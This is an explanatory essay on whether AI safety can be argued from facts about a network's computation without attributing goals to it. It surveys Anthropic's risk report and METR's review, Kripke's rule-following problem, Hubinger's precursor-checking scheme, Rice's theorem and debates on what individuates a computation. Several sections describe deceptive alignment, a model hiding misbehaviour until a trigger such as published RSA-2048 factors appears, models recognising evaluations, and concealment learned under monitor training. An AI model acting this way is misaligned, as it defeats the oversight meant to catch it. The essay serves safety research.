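# Mechanism-level safety claims that avoid attributing goals to neural networks

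## Why state safety without saying what a model wants

A safety claim about an AI system is a claim that the system will not cause some harm, or is unlikely to. Many such claims are goal attributions, which describe what the system wants or aims at, as when a developer says that a model wants to help its users and does not want to steal from them. A mechanism-level claim describes how a neural network computes its outputs and leaves open what the network wants or believes. For example, a person could accept or reject the claim "The text of an incoming email never affects which bank account this model pays" without any view on whether the model has wants.

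Interest in mechanism-level claims comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. One version of these claims borrows from computer security, where engineers try to prove that secret data cannot leak into public outputs. The disadvantage of mechanism-level claims is that a description of a computation implies little about harm until someone adds an argument connecting the two. A goal attribution, if true, predicts in a few words how a system will behave in situations that no one has examined.

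### What current safety claims rest on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a leading AI company currently argues for safety. Its case on misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, defined as an ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company relies on. Claim 3 is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across a wide range of inputs is very unlikely. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training processes, details of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Much of this support depends on Claim 1, because an absence of observed misconduct is good evidence only if a model could not easily have hidden it. One limitation Anthropic lists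 is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

In October 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the evidence well short of what would rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's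 internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on an earlier report's section about AI automating research and development, accepting the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere but finding the company's own evidence inadequate.

A claim that a model is not capable of something requires no view on its goals, but it no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. The safety case then has to rest on claims about misalignment, and none of Anthropic's eight such claims describes a property of the computation that an outsider could look for in the weights. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) complains more broadly that AI companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks good scores on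 alignment benchmarks do not help much, because training may have taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### Weights, activations, features and probes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. It then passes these lists through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer the network multiplies a list h by a table of numbers W, adds another list b, and applies a simple function σ to each entry, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

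h′ = σ(Wh + b)

The entries of W and b are weights, and the lists h and h′ are activations. The network computes new activations for each input, but its weights stay the same. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Developers choose the training examples and the scoring rule, but they do not set the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights. An automatic procedure then adjusts them in a very large number of small steps towards values that score better on the examples, so the trained network performs whatever arithmetic happened to score well.

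To study that arithmetic, researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they treat as single units of analysis. A feature is often a direction, given by a list of numbers v of the same length as h. The product v·h (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how strongly the feature is present. A person or another model typically looks at the texts on which v·h is largest and writes a label describing what the feature is about. If these texts all concern suspension bridges, the label is "bridges". The label is an interpretation, so further texts may show that it is wrong even though v·h was calculated correctly.

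A researcher using a probe starts from the property instead. To test whether a network registers that a sentence is in French, the researcher collects French and non-French sentences and trains a small classifier to tell them apart using only the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry the information in a form it can extract, but the network may not use that information. Both methods make it natural to talk about the content of an internal state, meaning what the state is about, such as a bridge, a language or a person. Some philosophers hold that content depends partly on a system's history and surroundings, in which case the activations alone could not determine it.

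### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein contains the classic statement of the trouble with reading a rule off behaviour. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57, and now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. On the commonsense view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes, the person once learnt a rule for "plus", and that rule already determined the answer to every sum, however large. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, quus:

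x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done fits quus exactly as well as plus. If the person meant quus, the right answer to 68 + 57 is 5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants the person a faultless memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, then asks which of these facts makes it true that they meant plus. Kripke considers an instruction in the person's head, but the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction. A disposition to answer with the sum looks better, but people have such dispositions only for numbers small enough to handle, so the sceptic redefines quus to differ from plus beyond that range. A disposition also concerns what a person would answer, and Kripke wanted a fact that shows what they should answer. He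 found it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything, and developed on Wittgenstein's behalf an account of meaning that does without such facts. Other philosophers think there is such a fact, and some of them defend a more careful theory of dispositions, while others take meaning plus to be a basic fact that does not reduce to anything else.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models. The training data take the place of the past sums, and success on them, or on any finite set of further tests, does not establish which rule governs the next case. Their experiments on addition make quus seem less far-fetched. Models that were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on collapsed on longer ones, and six remedies from the literature did not remove the collapse,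 though many postponed it. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) describes the same weakness in networks that work on lists. After training on lists of up to 20 items, a network may well fail on lists of 20,000. A network that fails on long numbers could be described as adding but making mistakes, or as computing something else that agrees with addition up to a certain length. Barman and colleagues prefer the second description because they think a system with the rule would get worse gradually. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what failing at addition should look like, and the network's answers fit both descriptions.

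Goals raise the same difficulty. Suppose developers reward a model for answers that human graders mark as true. The aims "give true answers" and "give answers that graders will mark as true" lead to the same output wherever the graders judge correctly, and differ only where someone could fool a grader. Even a complete record of outputs might not show which aim the model has, because a model that wanted approval and believed honesty was the surest way to get it would answer just as an honest model does. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the everyday example of a visitor who is silent in a cemetery. The visitor may be following a rule of reverence, or may have a sore throat and never have heard of the rule.

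Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, takes this kind of reasoning furthest in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American. Arvan argues that nobody can reliably interpret what a language model has learned, because it could have learned any of a practically infinite number of functions. Evidence from tests or from study of the network's inner workings covers only a tiny subset of the situations the model could face, and no safety test has covered a model that actually holds power over humanity. Arvan compares a model that tells humans the truth with one that tells them the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lies. All data from before that date fit both models. The date has passed, but the example works with any future date. Arvan concludes that only the means people use on each other,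 such as policing and social incentives, could keep AI systems in line.

Arvan overstates the number of possible prompts by calling it uncountable. A text model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million of them has a finite number of possible prompts, though that number has about five million digits. No one could test them all, so his practical point holds. A more serious problem is that his argument also counts against his own remedy, because the claim that police and incentives will deter a system tomorrow is also an extrapolation from a finite record. Arvan also treats studying a network's inner workings as another way of sampling its behaviour, which it need not be.

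### What fixed weights settle

A trained model is a finite object, and its developers have all of it. Once training stops, the weights determine the probabilities from which a program draws the next token, apart from small rounding differences between machines. This is true for every input, tested or untested, however we describe what the model is trying to do. Arvan's truthful model and its treacherous twin behave differently after some date, so they must differ in their weights or their inputs.

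A toy network shows how one can get from weights to a claim about every case. It has two inputs and one output, and both its weights are 1:

y = 1·x₁ + 1·x₂

We can prove from its weights that this network always returns the sum, for any numbers that the hardware can store and add. A list of correct sums, however long, would not prove this. To return 5 for numbers from 57 upwards, the network would need another part that switches on at 57, and it has none. If an engineer adds today's date as a third input with a weight of zero, the date will never change the answer.

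The sceptic may still ask whether the network means plus. Kripke rejected the idea that a machine could supply the fact that settles this, for reasons that bear on what makes something one computation rather than another. Mechanism-level claims are meant to avoid the question of meaning. They describe only what the network does with its inputs, on the assumption that any harm must come through its outputs.

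Large models are much harder to analyse this way. They can have hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can read off their behaviour from those as one can from two weights. The date was also easy to exclude in the two-weight model because it had its own input, whereas a language model can pick up the date from a news headline. A large model's weights still determine its output for every untested input, but that does not give us a way to find out what the output will be.

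### Four kinds of claim

The mechanism-level claims that researchers have proposed fall into four kinds, each with an example here.

- The model runs no internal search over long-term outcomes, where internal search means generating candidates, scoring them by some standard and selecting among them. Example: "When this model writes code, nothing inside it compares possible programs by their effects a year later."
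- An output arose from the same mechanisms as outputs on a trusted set, meaning inputs on which people take the model to behave normally. Example: "The model's report that the vault is secure came about in the same way as its reports during training."
- The model does not represent a certain thing. Example: "This model does not represent whether someone is testing it."
- One input cannot affect an output, a property that computer scientists call noninterference. Example: "Changing the body of the email never changes the account that receives the payment."

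None of the four examples mentions a desire, but they differ in how much they depend on content. The email example describes only inputs and outputs, while "represents whether someone is testing it" appears to describe what an internal state is about.

### Where content can enter

Content can enter a claim through its statement, the procedure that checks it, or the bridge premise (the further premise that a given property of the computation makes harm impossible or unlikely). It enters the claim about testing in all three places.

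The statement refers to content, but a researcher can rewrite it to avoid this. Let A be a thousand transcripts from safety tests and B a thousand from ordinary use. The new statement is that no linear probe, on any layer, distinguishes fresh examples of A from fresh examples of B with more than 52 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. It concerns two sets of texts and a number, and it is weaker than the original because a network could carry the information in a form that linear probes miss.

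Checking the claim can reintroduce assumptions about what the model's activations represent. One way to check it is to find the features with labels such as "artificial scenario" and confirm that they stay inactive on A. But if a label is wrong, or the relevant feature has a label that no one thought to look for, the model passes when it should not. Training the probes directly on A and B avoids feature labels. Someone still has to sort the transcripts into tests and ordinary use, but that is a judgement about where the texts came from, not about what the activations represent. The researcher must also match the two sets for length, format and topic, or the probe may succeed by detecting a difference unrelated to testing.

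Then there is the step to safety. One possible bridge premise is that a model which does not know that anyone is watching has no reason to hide its aims. Knowledge, reasons and aims are all back, and the care taken over the statement has gained nothing. Another premise uses only probability. Suppose that every output depends on the input only through the activations h at a certain layer, and that h has the same distribution on tests as in ordinary use. The outputs y must then have the same distribution too:

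if P(h | A) = P(h | B), then P(y | A) = P(y | B)

A model that meets this condition cannot issue a dangerous command more often in ordinary use than in tests, whatever its goals. But the condition requires far more than that some linear probes fail, and a realistic model will rarely meet it, because real work differs from tests in many ways that a useful model has to register. In this example, content can be removed from the bridge premise only by making a much stronger claim about the network, which is much harder to establish.

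## How a fact about a computation could rule out harm

Around 2020 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, worked out what a bridge premise must do and what else must be true before a developer can rely on it. Hubinger was mainly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to keep training from changing its real aims. Such a model would try to defeat any test for deception, so Hubinger proposed that developers look for a precursor, something that a model must have before it can deceive and that is easier to detect than deception.

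Hubinger's June 2022 post *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* gives the planning horizon as an example. Deception takes effort now and brings benefits later, so a model that plans only a very short way ahead would seem to gain nothing from it. A developer who kept the horizon short throughout training might never need to recognise deception.

### Three predicates and eight combinations

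The scheme uses three predicates, or yes-or-no properties, of a model M:

- S(M): the model is not catastrophic, in that it avoids whatever the developers most need to avoid, such as deception.
- A(M): the model has the chosen property, such as a short planning horizon.
- O_A(M): the overseer judges that the model has the chosen property. The overseer could be a team of engineers with tools for examining networks, or people working with AI assistance.

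S is a weak form of safety, and a model that does nothing at all satisfies it. Hubinger expected ordinary training to make the model useful. Two basic conditions connect the predicates:

A(M) → S(M)  
S(M) and O_A(M) → A(M)

The basic acceptability condition, A → S, is the bridge premise. It requires every catastrophic model to lack the chosen property, so it fails if a model can reach the bad behaviour without going through the precursor. The basic oversight condition requires the overseer's approval to be correct whenever the model is not catastrophic. It doesn't cover catastrophic models, because such a model might fool any overseer. Together the two conditions exclude three of the eight possible combinations of property, safety and approval.

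| S | A | O_A | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | possible: safe, and the overseer approves |
| yes | yes | no | possible: safe, but the overseer objects |
| yes | no | no | possible: safe, but the overseer objects |
| yes | no | yes | excluded by the oversight condition |
| no | yes | yes | excluded by the acceptability condition |
| no | yes | no | excluded by the acceptability condition |
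| no | no | no | possible: catastrophic, and the overseer objects |
| no | no | yes | possible: catastrophic, but the overseer approves |

The last row shows that a catastrophic model can still win approval, so approval of a finished model proves nothing by itself. The overseer could infer A from approval only by already knowing S, which is what the overseer wanted to find out. Hubinger proposed running the check throughout training and arguing that training never reaches the last two rows, which he called the danger zone.

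### Keeping training out of the danger zone

Hubinger called the models in the top row the effective model space. The next two rows form a buffer zone of safe models that the overseer rejects. Under the buffer condition, no single training step can take a model from the effective space into the danger zone. Without this condition, early success could mislead a developer. While a model is weak, any deception it starts is clumsy, and the overseer catches it each time. Once the model is competent enough to hide its deception from the start, one step can take it from the top row of the table to the bottom, and the overseer approves it both before and after. The condition is hard to establish even for one step, because a small change in the weights can greatly change what a network does, and an overseer who cannot check after every step needs it to hold over many.

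The oversight gradient condition requires every step in the buffer zone to move the model away from danger. Without it, the overseer could notice that the model has lost the property and lower its score, but the resulting adjustments could still push the model into the danger zone. Hubinger did not trust such adjustments once a model was deceptive, since a penalty for looking deceptive may only teach it to look honest. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites some evidence for this worry from work in which training models against a monitor of their written reasoning encouraged concealment. That work dealt with text, and tools that read activations might hold up better or worse.

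If training also starts outside the danger zone, the guarantee follows step by step. One training step cannot turn a model in the effective space into a catastrophic one, and it moves a model in the buffer zone further from catastrophe. S therefore holds for every model during training, and the overseer's approval of the last one establishes A. The assumption about the starting point is plausible for random weights, because a network has to understand its training before it can deceive its trainers. It is less secure when developers start from a pretrained language model.

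Hubinger added two competitiveness conditions. Performance competitiveness requires the best model in the effective space to be nearly as good as the best non-catastrophic model. This excludes a property such as "always returns a blank page", which is easy to check and implies safety but makes the model useless. The buffer condition makes this requirement harder to satisfy, because a wide buffer zone consists of safe models that the developer has to give up. Training competitiveness requires that the checks not make training much harder. This excludes a property that engineers could confirm only by studying each intermediate model for years.

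### Relaxed adversarial training

The overseer's verdict has to feed into training somehow, and testing outputs is a weak basis for it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an earlier post by Hubinger, works through a model that fails at random. Suppose it behaves acceptably on m independent training steps, and that beforehand every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in the next n steps is then

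n / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean steps, the odds of a failure somewhere in the next million are about even.

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the developer penalises the model for misbehaving on them. This fails if the model misbehaves only on inputs the adversary cannot find. Hubinger gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody had factored it when Hubinger wrote, so the adversary could not find the factors, but a model can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the correct factors would pass every test, and might then misbehave once somebody publishes them.

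Relaxed adversarial training, also Christiano's idea, which Hubinger developed, lets the adversary describe an input without producing it. A description d might be "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer estimates how likely such an input is in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on it. The penalty is the product of the two, for the worst description the adversary can find:

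penalty = max over d of P(d) × P(unacceptable | d)

Since nobody can run the model on such an input, the second estimate has to come from understanding how the model works. Hubinger concluded that the approach has little chance of working without much better tools for looking inside networks. He thought the hardest requirement was that there be some competitive model that an overseer could confirm, with high confidence, is acceptable.

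### Myopia as the chosen property

Hubinger's main candidate for A was myopia, which roughly means optimizing only for the present step. In a comment on his post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019; evhub is Hubinger's username), he considers a model trained to predict a human who consults that model. A far-sighted predictor might output a blank page, because a human with nothing to read is easier to predict later, whereas a myopic one would make the best prediction it could now.

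Stated this way, myopia is a goal attribution, and it does not imply S either. An agent that cares only about its own episode can still act as if it were trading with the future, and a deceptive model might do the same. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a game in which pressing a button gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes 10 points from its successor in the next. A myopic agent has a reason to press, but it may refrain if it knows that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with 1 − 10 = −9 points, whereas it has 0 if both refrain.

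The post also points out that for any sequence of actions, there is some myopic goal that fits it, such as "do not press the button". It expresses doubt that training would produce goals this contrived. A system with a short horizon may also have enough time to do damage. Alignment researcher Abram Demski objected in the comments on evhub's post that a system with a one-second horizon would use up the world's resources in half a second if that served its goal.

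A more exact wording of myopia specifies what the model should do: "return the action that your model of HCH would return". HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive definition due to Christiano:

HCH(q) = a human's answer to q, when the human can put further questions to HCH

If the human is asked whether a city should build a bridge, they might ask HCH what it would cost and how many people would use it. Other humans answer those questions, and they can ask HCH questions too. Nobody could assemble the whole tree of people, but a model could try to predict the tree's answer. This wording fixes the action, so it leaves no room for a contrived goal. The bridge premise is that HCH gives no catastrophic answers and that the model predicts HCH's answers well enough.

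However, "your model of HCH" says what part of the network is about. Suppose engineers find a component f that takes in a question and produces an answer, and confirm that the network always outputs f's answer unchanged. They still have to decide whether f is a model of HCH with some errors or an accurate model of something else, such as the answers that graders tend to accept, which is the plus and quus problem again. They could drop the mention of HCH and claim only that the output is always f's answer, unaffected by anything else. They might be able to check this mechanism-level claim, but it implies nothing about safety until someone shows that f's answers are safe, which the reference to HCH was meant to establish. The HCH wording comes closer to implying S than bare myopia, which leaves the goal open, but only because it specifies content.

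### What Rice's theorem rules out

One of Hubinger's reasons for checking A instead of S was Rice's theorem, which he took to show that no one can check for deceptive behaviour directly. Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in 1951. It applies to any property that depends only on what output a program gives for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

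The proof shows that any such algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had proved no algorithm can do. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever outputs the command "delete". For any program P and input i, we can write a new program that runs P on i, discards the result and then outputs "delete". The new program outputs "delete" exactly when P halts on i, so the checker would tell us whether any program halts on any input.

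Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the theorem to prove that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a non-trivial alignment condition on its outputs. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for an idealised kind of network that feeds its state back into itself.

The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. A simple search can establish that a program's text contains no delete command. If the programming language offers no other way to delete anything, the program will never delete anything. This is a simple example of A → S, although the search also rejects safe programs in which a delete command is present but never runs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that such properties fall outside the theorem, but dismisses them because safety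 depends on what a system does. That is true, but a property of the code can guarantee what the system does. Melo and colleagues themselves recommend assembling AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned.

A property outside the theorem can still be undecidable. For example, whether a given line of code ever runs depends on more than inputs and outputs, but no algorithm can decide it for all programs. Behavioural properties can sometimes be verified without testing every input, contrary to evhub's claim. The weights of the two-weight network are enough to prove that it always returns a sum, without any tests.

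A trained network is also much more limited than an arbitrary program, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and its prompts have a maximum length. Once someone has specified which outputs are bad, a computer could in principle check for them by trying every prompt. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines this question for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, in the form of whether any input makes a given transformer accept. For some idealised transformers, no algorithm can decide this, but it becomes decidable if the input length is limited or the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits.

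A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete even for simple networks only four numbers wide. A computer can quickly confirm a bad input once it has one, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If such a network can run on its own output without limit, it can carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem applies again. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) covers transformers with fixed precision and inputs of any length. It shows that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so a general method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer in the worst case.

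As Großmann acknowledges, worst-case results like these do not show that every particular system is hard to verify. They also give no special reason to check A instead of S, because proving that no part of the network ever does such a thing, on any input, may be just as hard. The better reasons are practical, since developers can choose A and can train networks in which it is easy to check. If the precursor comes first, they can also check a model that is not yet deceptive.

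### The agenda after 2022

Hubinger's full write-up appeared online in July 2022, after he had stopped working on it and changed some of his views. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* kept precursor checking but made it depend on a long series of advances in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. The overseer would need tools that can show something is absent from an entire network and that stay accurate when developers train against them. Hubinger judged that there had been essentially no progress on making tools withstand such training, even tools that cover only individual parts of a network.

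His later work at Anthropic included deliberately building misaligned models. In episode 39 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2024), he discusses two such projects, which studied how misalignment arises and whether developers can remove it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hope to detect a network's structure as it forms during training, and to use it to estimate how the finished model will behave.

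## Whether a computation can be identified without saying what it represents

Mechanism-level claims depend on our being able to say which computation a system performs without saying what its states represent. Many philosophers of mind deny that we can. Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, wrote that there is "no computation without representation". Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, describes this view as the current orthodoxy.

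The dispute is about individuation, or what makes something one computation rather than another. On the semantic view, content, meaning what a computation represents, always plays some part in this. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, separates two versions of the view. In the first, content distinguishes things that compute, such as laptops and brains, from things that do not, such as stomachs and hurricanes. In the second, content helps determine whether two computing systems perform the same computation. Shagrir defends both. Fodor held the first but rejected the second, because he thought computations differ only in syntax, the form of the symbols they work on.

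On a non-semantic view, content never plays either part. People who hold such a view usually agree that computers process meaningful symbols, but they think the meaning makes no difference to which computation a computer performs. Michael Rescorla holds that content matters to some computations, such as those that cognitive scientists study, but not to others. Shagrir agrees with his opponents that a circuit responds only to voltages and never to their meaning, but he disagrees with them about how we should classify what the circuit does.

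### A device that is both an AND gate and an OR gate

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst, 2016) discusses an example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak, in which a gate outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are 5 volts, and otherwise outputs 0 volts. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, this is an AND gate. If 5 volts instead stands for 0 and 0 volts for 1, the same gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it an OR gate. Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, but nothing in the gate requires this.

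Swapping the labels doesn't change how the physical states are grouped, with the 5-volt states in one group and the 0-volt states in the other. Shagrir's own example changes the grouping. His device distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (L, 0–3 volts), medium (M, 4–6 volts) and high (H, 7–10 volts). It outputs H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M in every other case. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so a table of its behavior needs only six rows.

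| Inputs | Output | If only H counts as 1 | If M and H both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, M | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, L | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the complete behaviour of an AND gate, and the fourth is that of an OR gate. Shagrir calls this simultaneous implementation, in which one physical system implements several automata at the same time, in the same place and through the same physical properties. An automaton is an abstract machine made up of states and rules for moving between them.

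A device made of several gates can also compute different functions depending on which of H, M and L count as 1. Shagrir describes a second gate that outputs H if exactly one input is H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. If only H counts as 1, this is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. If M counts as 1 too, it is an OR gate. Now suppose both of Shagrir's gates receive the same two inputs. If only H counts as 1, the pair adds one-digit binary numbers. The AND gate supplies the left digit and the XOR gate the right, so 1 + 1 gives 10. If M counts as 1 too, the pair is two OR gates.

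Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued for the much stronger claim that almost every physical system implements every automaton. Searle's example was a wall that implements the word processor WordStar. Most philosophers reply that this works only if we group physical states arbitrarily. That reply does not apply to Shagrir's device, because both of his groupings put neighbouring voltages together and follow the device's causal structure. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) concludes that, except in special cases, the dynamics of a physical system do not determine which function it computes. This is awkward, according to *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation* (Curtis-Trudel, 2022), because explaining what a system does by its computation seems to require one description at a time, yet a system that fits any computational description seems to fit many.

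### The master argument

Shagrir builds what he calls the master argument for the semantic view on this device. It has four steps:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify the system by its computation, we may go by one of these automata in one context and by a different one in another.
3. Something further must therefore settle which automaton counts in a given context.
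4. What settles it is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

He concludes that content helps to determine which computation a system performs.

To support the second step, Shagrir compares two machines. The first is the pair of gates that adds under one grouping and is two OR gates under the other. The second also adds, with an AND gate and an XOR gate, but cannot also be read as two OR gates. While two people use these machines for addition, we would say that the machines perform the same computation. Suppose the person with the first machine then uses it for a task that relies on the two OR gates. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but we would no longer say that the two machines perform the same computation.

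The third step is needed because implementing an automaton is not enough to fix a machine's computation. Shagrir accepts that a metal bar and a wooden bar at 20 degrees are alike in temperature, with no further fact needed to select temperature from among their properties, and says that both machines implement the adder in the same way. But when we classify a machine by its computation, we can leave out an automaton that it also implements.

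As for the fourth step, the voltages do not determine whether the device computes AND or OR, because they are the same under both groupings. Suppose the three-voltage device sorts fruit, and an output of L means "apple" while M and H both mean "orange". Then only the difference between L and the other two voltages matters, and the device is an OR gate. If L and M mean "apple" and only H means "orange", it is an AND gate. Replacing "apple" and "orange" with "red" and "green" throughout would not change which gate it is, because that depends only on which states share a content and which differ.

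This gives content a modest role, and something other than content might be able to supply the pattern. Shagrir also considers only devices that already carry content. He accepts that the argument is compatible with a position like Rescorla's, on which content matters when a system has it, and he relies on a separate argument that every computing system has content.

### Identifying a computation by what is inside the device

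Dewhurst agrees that nothing inside the gate makes it AND rather than OR, but he thinks its computation is still determinate because he takes the computation to be the pattern of voltages itself. On this view, the first two columns of the table describe it completely. In the two-voltage case, he compares Sprevak's gate with its mirror image, which outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts. Either could serve as an AND gate in some circuit, but anyone who finds both in one circuit can tell them apart by their voltages. We can therefore identify the device first and then assign 0 and 1 however we like. Dewhurst also favors this order because, if content helped to determine computation, philosophers who hope to explain content through computation would be arguing in a circle.

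Dewhurst has difficulty saying when two devices perform the same computation. An adder that distinguishes three voltages and one that distinguishes two have different physical patterns, so on his account they perform different computations, though he allows that they carry out the same algorithm. No two physical devices are exactly alike, so his account, taken to the extreme, implies that no two ever perform the same computation. Dewhurst calls this a serious issue and says he is unsure how best to answer it. He considers letting experts decide which physical differences matter, as cardiologists do when they treat two hearts as the same kind of organ. He also considers accepting the consequence.

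Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids part of the problem by leaving out the voltages. He identifies the computation with a functional profile, which uses one letter for all the physical values that the device treats alike. Shagrir's gate outputs A if both inputs are A, C if both are C, and B otherwise. A hydraulic device with three levels of water pressure could have the same profile and so perform the same computation. Coelho Mollo thinks it is right that a two-voltage AND gate would not count as performing this computation, since a device with three levels can do more.

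Shagrir replies with the example of a batch of sensors that all sense by implementing the same automaton. If the engineers later discover that some of the sensors also implement a second automaton and others a third, he thinks the engineers would still say that all the sensors perform the same computation. He also cites the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained how the visual system finds edges by specifying a mathematical function that it computes. Scientists count this as a good computational explanation whatever finer distinctions the neurons make. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo would have to say that such an explanation is not, strictly, about computation.

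They accept that two devices can share a logical function, and that content may help to determine which function it is. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether to call the pattern of physical states or the logical function the "computation". Shagrir describes how scientists talk more accurately than Dewhurst does, but that does not show that Dewhurst's description of the device is missing anything.

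Another proposal identifies the computation with the whole set of automata the device implements, or with the most detailed of them. Shagrir answers that two devices can share one automaton and differ in the others. Someone explaining a particular task will pick out the automaton relevant to it, as his second step says.

### Purposes and surroundings

Maley considers Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account the most developed attempt to define computation without representation. A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose activities together produce something. On Piccinini's account, a computing system is a mechanism whose purpose is to process vehicles according to a rule, in the sense that a heart's purpose is to pump blood. A vehicle is a variable or one of its values, such as a voltage, and a rule is any map from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. The processing must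 be medium-independent, meaning roughly that it depends only on differences between the vehicles and not on what they are made of. A pocket calculator qualifies because its purpose is to turn inputs into outputs by a rule that depends only on differences between voltage levels.

Maley objects that a lawn sprinkler also follows a rule in this sense, since it maps water pressure and nozzle position to a spray. The requirement of medium independence would have to exclude it. The designers of a device decide that voltages between 4.5 and 5.5 count as 1, but nobody has made such a decision for a neuron. Maley concludes that the account either counts too many things as computing or cannot include natural systems such as brains without presupposing that they compute.

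Piccinini accepts the master argument as far as its third step. He agrees that something outside the device settles which automaton counts, but he thinks causes and purposes can settle this without content. Suppose the three-voltage gate drives an arm that moves when the output is H and stays still when it is M or L. The gate is then working as an AND gate, and we can say so without saying what any voltage represents. Piccinini thinks such facts can be found close to the device. They might concern a computer's keyboard and display, or an animal's sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

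Shagrir replies with a case in which the arm's movement, like the gate's output, comes in degrees. Suppose an output of M moves the arm a little and an output of H moves it a lot. The gate is an OR gate if a small movement counts as movement, and an AND gate if it doesn't. Looking at what the arm reaches may not settle the question either, because a large movement could reach an apple that a small one doesn't, while the small one could still reach small apples.

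Other philosophers do consider facts further outside the system, such as its evolutionary history. Two species of rodent could have the same brain circuit, with one input for hunger, another for the sight of food, and an output that sends the animal out to forage. One species may have survived by foraging only when it was hungry and saw food, and the other, which hoards, by foraging whenever either was true. The circuit's purpose would then be to compute AND in the first species and OR in the second. On some theories of representation, having such a purpose is enough for a state to represent something. Shagrir could accept that result, since his view allows that content may turn out to consist in something non-semantic.

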